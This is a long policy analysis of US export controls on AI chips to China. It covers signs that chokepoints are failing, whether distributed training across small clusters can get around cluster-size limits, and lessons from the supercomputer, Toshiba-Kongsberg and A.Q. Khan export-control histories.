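Fear of controls changed what some companies did. YMTC, the memory maker, began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, with more than 800 people working on it full time. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at that point. It was reacting to the US government's decision in 2018 to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from US chips.

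A later CSIS analysis by different authors argues that the controls have clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. Chinese toolmakers had 10–15% of their home market before the controls. Their share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, and reached 40% in etching and deposition. Bernstein's estimates are lower but also rising. CSIS thinks the gains probably came mostly from equipment for older chips. Similarly, Hsiao (2026) finds in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that China hasn't closed the gap in lithography, high-end measurement tools or the most advanced chips.

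Chinese companies are also still shifting to local AI chips. In a June survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, cited by Tom's Hardware, companies planned to raise the share of their AI chip budgets spent on local products from 30% to 46% within a year.

So far the slowing effect looks larger where it matters most for AI. Memory limits Huawei's output, and without the HBM controls the company could have bought as much as it could afford. The acceleration is strongest in older chips and in tools that China could already nearly make. It could still become more important with time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Huawei would have made 5 million chips a year without controls, growing by 20% a year, but makes 1.5 million with them, growing by 60%. Its annual output would catch up after just over four years:

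5 × 1.2⁴ ≈ 10.4 million

1.5 × 1.6⁴ ≈ 9.8 million

Relaxing the controls now might not undo the acceleration. Chinese industry observers quoted in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*, an article in the state-run Global Times, call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes the controls. The earlier CSIS paper also argues that no change in US policy would persuade Beijing to give up, but it concludes that the controls should be stricter.

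The two supply chains have already begun to separate. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers were requiring toolmakers to keep US citizens out of their supply chains and to ship from outside the United States. A Japanese executive described plans for duplicate supply chains, one for each bloc.

### Signs that a chokepoint is failing

Some signs would show fairly early that China was replacing what it had been denied:

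| What to watch | Late 2026 | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM | Yields of 20–30%, small quantities | Yields above 50% in volume production |
| Memory in Huawei's chips | About half its chips use slower memory | Chinese HBM in most of them |
| Lithography | China depends on ASML's immersion machines | Factories print 7-nanometre chips on Chinese machines |
| Training | Leading labs prefer Nvidia | Labs choose Ascend even when they can get Nvidia |
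| Exports | Huawei has few chips to spare | Large sales outside China |

Announcements are weaker evidence. According to CSIS, Chinese scientists have reportedly built an EUV machine in Shenzhen using parts from older ASML machines. One working prototype doesn't show that China can build reliable machines in the numbers a factory needs. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's main lithography company, showed a model of its next machine at a trade fair in November 2026. It was a dry machine, not the immersion kind that SMIC relies on for its finest circuits.

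Market share can also overstate China's progress. UBS, a bank, thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. The share could rise that much simply because foreign chips stopped arriving, even if China had far fewer chips than it wanted. The price Chinese buyers pay for smuggled Nvidia chips would be a better indicator. If it fell towards the normal price while smuggling was falling, Chinese chips would probably be replacing Nvidia's.

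## Whether many small clusters can do the work of a large one

Limits on cluster size, such as the 12 million TPP in the November 2026 rule, are based on the assumption that scattered chips are less useful than the same chips together. That is still true for training large models, though less so than a few years ago, but it is hardly true for running them.

### Why training needs fast links

A model in training has billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that become its weights. At each step, the chips process a batch of text, work out how every parameter should change, and share the results so that all copies of the model stay identical. Chips may do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

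Suppose two sites train a model with 100 billion parameters, each taking up 2 bytes, over a link of 10 gigabits per second. An update to every parameter is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits:

1,600 ÷ 10 = 160 seconds

If each step takes 10 seconds of computing, the chips are idle for 160 of every 170 seconds, which makes training a model this way impractical.

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues proposed a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and then the sites share how far each parameter has moved. Software combines these changes into a new common starting point. If the sites share updates only every 500 steps:

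160 ÷ (500 × 10 + 160) ≈ 3% of the time

Later methods reduce the traffic further by rounding the numbers, sending only the largest changes, or sending part of the model while the chips keep computing.

The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured the effect on a small language model's perplexity, a score for how badly it predicts text. With two sites, perplexity was 34.1 when they shared every step, 35.4 when they shared every 128 steps, and 36.4 when they shared every 512. With four sites, sharing every 128 steps gave slightly lower perplexity than sharing every step, so some of these differences are probably noise.

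Training also becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of about six.

### What developers have trained this way

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. The communities have published more full training runs, but the companies matter more for export controls.

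*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest community training run that has been described in detail. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. They alternated 20 minutes of computing with about 70 seconds of exchanging compressed updates, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time.

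The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. The model did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on five of the other six tests. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models used different data. The run is good evidence that the method works at this size, but it doesn't show how much the slow links reduced the model's quality.

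The run was also small. Twenty participants with eight B200s each have 160 chips, or about 5.8 million TPP. A Chinese company could rent that much in a single data centre without reaching the legal limit.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes how Google used a newer version of DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across its own sites in four US regions, with links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Models trained with it averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. This small gap is compatible with Epoch AI's less favourable figure, because a model trained with a third less compute may score only slightly lower.

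Large companies also have reasons unrelated to export controls to improve these methods, including reliability. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulated hardware failures among 2.4 million chips. In the simulation, a conventional system that could work around failed chips spent 40% of its time on useful training, while a system divided into 16 independent groups spent 86%.

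Developers may also split training across sites to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* finds that a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects developers to build larger single sites first. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are already working on networks that join data centres in different regions. Such sites would be huge and linked by dedicated cables, so a government could still find them fairly easily.

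### What a cluster at the limit can train

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of the peak. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, 758 H100s could therefore perform:

758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Because TPP adjusts for bit length, other chips at the limit give a similar result. Training at 8-bit precision, as DeepSeek did for much of V3, could nearly double that result.

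A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed to train a model at six times its parameters times its training tokens. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open project that uses 23 billion parameters per token and 18 trillion tokens:

6 × 23 × 10⁹ × 18 × 10¹² ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

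DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. The table compares these and other runs with a cluster at the limit:

| Model | Operations | Time for 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024, over the internet) | 6 × 10²² | 2 days |
| Covenant-72B (2026, over the internet) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 18 days |
| Marin (2026) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 96 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
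| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 years |
| Most of Anthropic's 2026 models | Up to 10²⁶ | Up to 11 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

A company that stays just under the limit could therefore repeat DeepSeek's 2024 achievement in about four months, but it couldn't train a frontier model in any useful time. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) put the largest site's capacity at over 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month. Frontier sites have grown since then. According to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, SpaceX's Colossus 2 now has 550,000 Blackwell chips, which is roughly 2,300 times the limit.

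The row for Anthropic matters most for policy. Grok 4 is the largest run in a summary by Epoch AI, which found that frontier training compute had grown about fivefold a year. But *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a recent Anthropic statement that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and often considerably less. A reply to the post notes that the company's largest models may have used more. Even so, a small cluster is closer to being able to train a very good model than the largest runs suggest.

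### A hundred thousand chips at 133 sites

Suppose Tencent did replace its cancelled lease with 100,000 H100s at 133 sites, each just under the limit. In one place, the chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Extending Epoch AI's trend from eight sites to 133 gives a loss of about 2.6 times:

3.1 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

Spreading the chips across 133 sites would waste more than 60% of their compute, leaving the equivalent of about 39,000 H100s in one building. That would still provide more compute than Anthropic needed for most of its 2026 models. But the estimate extrapolates a long way from small experiments, and nobody has published a training run of this size over so many sites. Tencent would also have to keep all the sites working together for three months.

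Epoch AI is sceptical that projects training models over the internet will reach the frontier this decade. Their largest training runs have grown about 20-fold a year, and if that continued, they would take five and a half years to catch up. Epoch AI thinks the networking problems are solvable and that persuading enough people to contribute chips is harder. That obstacle matters less for a large Chinese company, which can pay for chips instead of relying on volunteers.

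### Running a model at many sites

A company can run a model by putting a complete copy at each site and sending each user's request to one of them. The copies don't need to exchange updates, so 100 sites can serve nearly as many people as one site with the same total number of chips. Slow connections matter only if they delay the answers.

Barnett writes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a single cluster of only a few. He estimates that the weights of one of the best open models take up about 1 terabyte. Thirteen H100s have enough memory to store them, and two eight-chip servers would leave some room for users' requests. A data centre just under the legal limit could hold about 47 such pairs of servers.

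Aarne and Petrie make a similar distinction in their work on secure hardware. Breaking rules on AI development requires compromising many chips, while a few are enough to break rules on how people use a finished model. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and research institutes couldn't train a model near the frontier, but if each had 80 gigabytes of memory, together they could run three copies of a large open model.

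The TPP limit is also a poor measure of a site's capacity for running models. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on Epoch AI's index of this capacity, reports that one GB300 can do the work of eight H200s on long tasks for AI agents. The GB300's B300 processor counts as only 3.4 H200s in TPP. At the legal limit, a site with 223 B300s could have more than twice the running capacity of one with 758 H200s. The real advantage may be smaller, because in a test with the Kimi K3 model the GB300 reached only about half the speed that the index predicted.

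In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and developers adjust the weights to favour the better ones. Generating the attempts only requires running the model, so many sites can share the work. Prime Intellect, a company that works on decentralised training, used more than 800 machines in this way for its INTELLECT-2 model. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. A limit on cluster size therefore restricts training less as developers rely more on this method.

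The total number of chips still matters for widespread use. A Chinese company that wants to serve hundreds of millions of people needs a great deal of compute, wherever the chips are located. Controls on total supply can limit how much compute it has, but a limit on each site can't, because the company can spread its chips across more sites.

### Falling compute needs

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Suppose a government wanted to stop small clusters from training a model as good as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today:

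| Yearly fall in compute needed | When 758 H100s could train it in 90 days | Limit that keeps pace, after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.4 years | 253 H100s | 84 H100s |
| 10 times | 1.6 years | 76 H100s | 8 H100s |
| 60 times | 11 months | 13 H100s | Less than one |

Any limit on cluster size would soon become unworkable at the fast end of the range, while a government would have several years at the slow end.

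The estimates differ so much partly because the gain from a new method depends on the size of the run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design saves only 10% on a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Researchers who tested it at different sizes would report very different rates of progress. So the smallest clusters may also benefit less than assumed in the table.

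Estimates also vary in which kinds of progress they include. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored similarly at predicting text, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time to later stages of training and to models that reason before answering. A study of text prediction alone would miss most of the progress that a study of performance on difficult tasks would include.

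### Lower limits, memory limits and linked sites

Barnett suggests lowering the maximum size of unmonitored clusters if distributed training improves. A lower limit is simple to write into a rule, but it makes monitoring harder and more intrusive. A limit of 84 H100s would cover anyone with 11 full servers, including some universities and many small cloud companies. BIS, with its small staff, would have to rely even more on sellers to check their customers.

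Barnett also mentions a cap on memory at unmonitored sites. In DiLoCo, each site holds a complete copy of the model, and a common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore need about 16 terabytes at each site, the combined memory of 200 H100s. A cap below that would stop a site from training its own copy, however long it ran.

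The memory cap would have to be much lower to stop anyone from running the model, because the finished weights might take up only 1 terabyte. Developers can also divide a model between sites so that none holds all of it. The company Pluralis has trained a model this way, but it had only 8 billion parameters, far below the frontier, so the cap might still work for some years. Like a limit on speed, it would become less useful as smaller models improved.

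Restricting the links between chips looks less promising. BIS tried that in 2022, and Nvidia's customers largely worked around it. Ansari cites research showing that large training runs can now use about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Governments could restrict research on distributed training, as Barnett's proposed regime would, but Google and others have already published the main methods.

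Counting linked sites together, as the November rule does, addresses distributed training more directly than lowering the limit for every site. It leaves small independent operators alone but still covers a company that joins 133 sites to train one model. However, it is difficult to prove that sites are linked. Covenant's participants needed no special cables and exchanged updates through an ordinary cloud storage service. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic patterns, but expects that capable adversaries might hide them.

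BIS could avoid this problem by limiting the total compute that each Chinese company rents across all sites. The limit would cover both training and running models, and nobody would have to detect whether the sites were linked. Every provider would have to report its Chinese customers and their ultimate owners to BIS, because no single provider could calculate a customer's total.

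## What happened when earlier export controls met dispersed supply

Linking many small machines to do the work of a large one is an old way around export controls. It was one of the main reasons the United States gave up most of its limits on supercomputers by 2006.

### Supercomputers

Until the mid-1980s, US controls covered nearly every computer a company might sell to a communist country. Personal computers made this impractical. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, describes how factories around the world were making millions of small machines and selling them through countless dealers. The Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of these machines, including IBM's PC-XT, in January 1985. It kept its strictest controls for supercomputers, which only a few American and Japanese firms made. In 1984 the US and Japanese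 governments agreed to control these jointly, starting with a list of about ten models.

In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit on peak speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Washington then raised the limit repeatedly, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, record. The figures from 1996 are for China, Russia and other countries in the same group:

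| Year | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military users) |
| 1999 | 12,300 (6,500 for military users) |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The export limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary processors were improving so quickly. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues found that a group of military tasks, including weather forecasting and battlefield surveillance, needed at least 10,000 MTOPS. By 2004 most new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000. The computing power these tasks needed didn't grow, so no limit could have kept these uses from China for much longer than nine years.

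Some countries built their own supercomputers from parts they could buy freely. India's weather bureau received an American Cray supercomputer in 1986, but the conditions of sale kept other scientists from using it. Indian institutes responded by linking commercial Western microprocessors to build their own. India had no advanced chip industry, but by 1995 it had installed more than 30 of its Param supercomputers, some in Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom.

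GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, found that clusters of readily available computers had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the export limit then in force. GAO called the controls ineffective because they treated each machine separately. But officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. When the government raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO objected that countries of concern could now buy machines they had struggled to build. The controls had therefore still caused some difficulty, even though they could no longer deny anyone a given amount of computing.

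Computers above the limit also got past the controls. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules, and after two years of negotiation Russia agreed only to move them to a commercial centre in the same town. By January 2002 US officials had a backlog of about 700 end-use inspections, some for computers that were no longer advanced enough to need a licence.

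In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. It counts only 64-bit calculations and multiplies each processor's speed by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, a specialised kind that applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. With the limit at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, the unweighted limits were:

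Vector processors: 0.75 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.83 trillion operations per second

Other processors: 0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 trillion operations per second

BIS set the 2006 limit at this level partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary parts were already among the world's 500 fastest computers. In effect, it had stopped trying to control such clusters and focused instead on specialised machines that few firms could make. Even that limit became outdated quickly. A single H100, announced in 2022, performs about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, nearly 14 times the 2006 limit for ordinary processors.

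AI chips are harder to replace with ordinary hardware than supercomputers were. Supercomputers lost their advantage because purchases by homes and offices funded ever better processors, whereas the best AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that ordinary computers don't use. Gaming and workstation cards come closest to a mass-market substitute. BIS's November 2026 rule also corrects the flaw that GAO found by adding up all the chips that a data centre provides to Chinese customers.

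BIS has done less about outdated limits. Goodman and colleagues wanted a review at least every 12 months, because the government tended to wait until industry complained. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for AI training, with an expert panel that regularly revises the limit and regulators who can change it quickly.

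### Which computers a government can control

Goodman and colleagues also developed a method for choosing a limit. The lowest sensible limit is the speed of the best computer that a hostile country can already make or that the government can't realistically stop it from getting. In mid-1995 they put this at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. The highest sensible limit is just below the speed needed for the least demanding military task that requires a computer faster than that, which they put at about 7,000 MTOPS. A limit isn't worth having if the best computer on the market is barely faster than the best uncontrollable one.

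Governments can most easily control large, expensive computers that makers sell directly to a few customers. The makers interviewed for the study thought they would lose track of their machines somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. Cheaper machines were harder to control because many university and company departments could buy one costing less than about $500,000 on their own authority. Makers also relied on their service engineers as their "eyes and ears", so machines that customers could upgrade and maintain themselves were harder to monitor.

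Export controls worked much less well on single processors. Goodman, Levin and colleagues note in *High-Performance Computing* (1994) that manufacturers made common processors in volumes of 100,000 or more. A smuggler could pack tens or hundreds of them in a suitcase, and owners replaced broken ones without a repair engineer.

The same test gives different answers for a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips and for one AI chip. For the price of a chip, Rebuilding.tech values 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each:

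| Factor | Hard to control if | Rack of 72 chips | Single chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Easy to move | Over a tonne, with liquid cooling | Fits in a suitcase |
| Price | Below about $500,000 | About $3 million | About $25,000 |
| Number sold | More than 200 to several thousand | Tens of thousands a year | Millions a year |
| Sales route | Sold through dealers | Server makers and some resellers | Many resellers |
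| Upgrades | Owners can do them alone | Linking racks takes specialists | Owners can add chips to a server |
| Dependence on the maker | Runs for years without help | Cooling and networking need support | Owners replace it when it fails |

The rack does well on size and price but badly on numbers. If all of Nvidia's expected output for 2026 went into racks of B300s, it would fill about 94,000 of them:

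23,000,000 H100-equivalents ÷ 3.4 per B300 ÷ 72 ≈ 94,000

The Gigabyte rack found in Shanghai shows that even a rack-sized machine can go missing. A single chip meets none of the test's criteria. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software could restore some of the company's ability to monitor its hardware, but only where customers install it.

Goodman and colleagues thought a system became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, once owners began to resell it. The first Blackwell chips shipped in late 2024, so they would be reaching that point now. The current shortage may delay resale, because owners have more reason to keep their old chips.

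### Toshiba, Kongsberg and eight milling machines

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a committee in Paris they set up in 1949. Members kept a common list of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc and could block one another's sales, but each government had to check its own exporters.

The list included milling machines that move in three or more directions at once. The best could carve very smooth submarine propellers, which are quieter and so harder for an enemy to track. Bown (2023) explains that Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg made leading-edge products that competed with American ones and were beyond the reach of US export law.

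King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how a Soviet trading organisation with KGB links approached Toshiba Machine, Toshiba's machine-tool subsidiary, through a small Japanese trading company. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis machines, each two storeys high and weighing over 220 tonnes, for $17.4 million. Kongsberg supplied the computers and software that controlled them. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that the machines had only two axes, Kongsberg told the Norwegian government that its equipment was for a simpler model, and both governments approved the exports. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more advanced machines, disguised as drilling equipment.

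Large machines are hard to smuggle, but their size didn't help here because the exporters had licences and lied in the paperwork. The allies didn't expose the sales until 1987, several years after the machines had gone into use. According to one account, an employee of the trading company reported the sales to CoCom. The CIA's *The Toshiba Case*, a personal account from inside the agency, says that Norway admitted the violations early that year and Japan only by July, after months of delay.

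Estimates of the damage to the US Navy run from $1 billion to $100 billion. Some Soviet submarines had become quieter before Toshiba Machine's equipment arrived, so it can't explain all of the improvement. Even the lowest estimate is about 35 times the $28 million that the company received.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and increased the penalties for export offences. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, and CoCom's members promised stronger licensing and enforcement. In 1988 Congress banned imports from both firms for three years, but none of these measures recovered the machines.

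ASML's lithography machines are the closest modern parallel to the milling machines that Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg supplied to the Soviet Union. Both kinds of machine last for years and need support from their maker, and Kongsberg signed a five-year service agreement with its Soviet customer. One dishonest sale of lithography machines would do less harm, because a large chip industry needs hundreds of them, whereas eight milling machines could make propellers for much of a navy. The US government also has more power over ASML than it had over Toshiba Machine, because ASML's machines contain American parts.

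CoCom closed in 1994, after its members stopped agreeing on which countries the controls should target. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, each government makes its own licensing decisions, so one member may sell what another has refused to sell. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* notes that some policymakers now prefer smaller groups of like-minded countries. The United States already works this way with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking equipment. A small group can agree more easily, but the Toshiba case shows that every member still has to verify that its companies are selling what they claim.

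### Khan's workshops

The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group now has 48 members, which coordinate their controls voluntarily, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. Its "trigger list" covers goods made especially for nuclear use. Under the group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers*, a member should sell these only if the buyer's government formally promises not to use them for nuclear explosives. Members added a second list in 1992, after learning how Iraq had equipped its weapons programme. This list covers industrial goods, such as certain machine tools, that can also help make nuclear weapons.

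Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, found ways around both lists. In the 1970s he took designs for uranium-enriching centrifuges from his work for a Dutch company and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. His network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

For Libya, the network ordered different parts from workshops in several countries, including Malaysia, Turkey and South Africa. A broker in Dubai placed orders and arranged shipping. One Malaysian engineering company made thousands of centrifuge parts and later said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia wasn't a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had no general law on strategic exports until 2010.

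*Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counts every known case of nuclear proliferation that drew on diverted foreign supplies as a failure of export control. The controls may still have slowed some buyers, such as Libya, which never got a working enrichment plant.

Governments responded in three main ways:

- **Catch-all controls** require a licence for any product, listed or not, if the exporter knows or has reason to suspect that it will help a weapons programme. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted them in 2004.
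- **Interdiction** means stopping suspicious shipments on the way. In 2003 the United States and ten other countries launched the Proliferation Security Initiative to cooperate on this. That October, American and British intelligence traced Malaysian centrifuge parts to a German ship, the BBC China, and its owner agreed to divert it to Italy for inspection. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later.
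- **UN Security Council Resolution 1540**, passed in 2004, requires every country to have export, transit and brokering controls for goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Malaysia has already used the catch-all clause in its 2010 law to require permits for exports of US AI chips. Interdiction is less promising than catch-all controls, because smugglers can send chips by air and inspectors can't tell a diverted chip from a legal one by looking at it. A chip version of Resolution 1540 is very unlikely while the controls are aimed at China, which could veto it.

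### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use nuclear item but a single firm at several steps of chipmaking, which suggests that AI chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods. His reference list omits the source for the nuclear figures, so they are hard to check.

Counts like these also leave out firms that could become suppliers. Khan's network could give a design to an ordinary engineering company and soon have usable centrifuge parts, but no such company could quickly make an EUV machine from a design. The time a new supplier would need is therefore a better measure of a chokepoint's strength than the number of existing suppliers. By that measure, the chokepoints at the top of the chip supply chain are much stronger than those in the nuclear supply chain ever were. The trade in finished servers is more like Khan's network,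 with its brokers, shell companies and false paperwork.

The quantity a buyer needs also differs. A few thousand centrifuges can enrich enough uranium for about one bomb a year, so even a modest leak can be a disaster, and the uranium stays usable almost indefinitely. A company training the largest AI models needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and must keep buying newer ones to stay competitive. Belfield argues that the need for newer chips makes them hard to stockpile. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about 3% of world compute, and Nvidia's expected 2026 output would by itself reduce that share to about 1.5%.

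Fast turnover also leaves less time for enforcement. The allies took six years to expose Toshiba Machine's first sale, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology for well over a decade. After six years, most smuggled AI chips would be far behind the best, and their owners would already have trained their models.

Renting chips has no good nuclear equivalent. Companies that enrich uranium for foreign customers decide how far to enrich it, and the customers get a physical material that inspectors can measure. A company that rents chips in another country can train a model there and download it without moving any hardware across a border. CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) warned about this route three and a half years before BIS restricted it.
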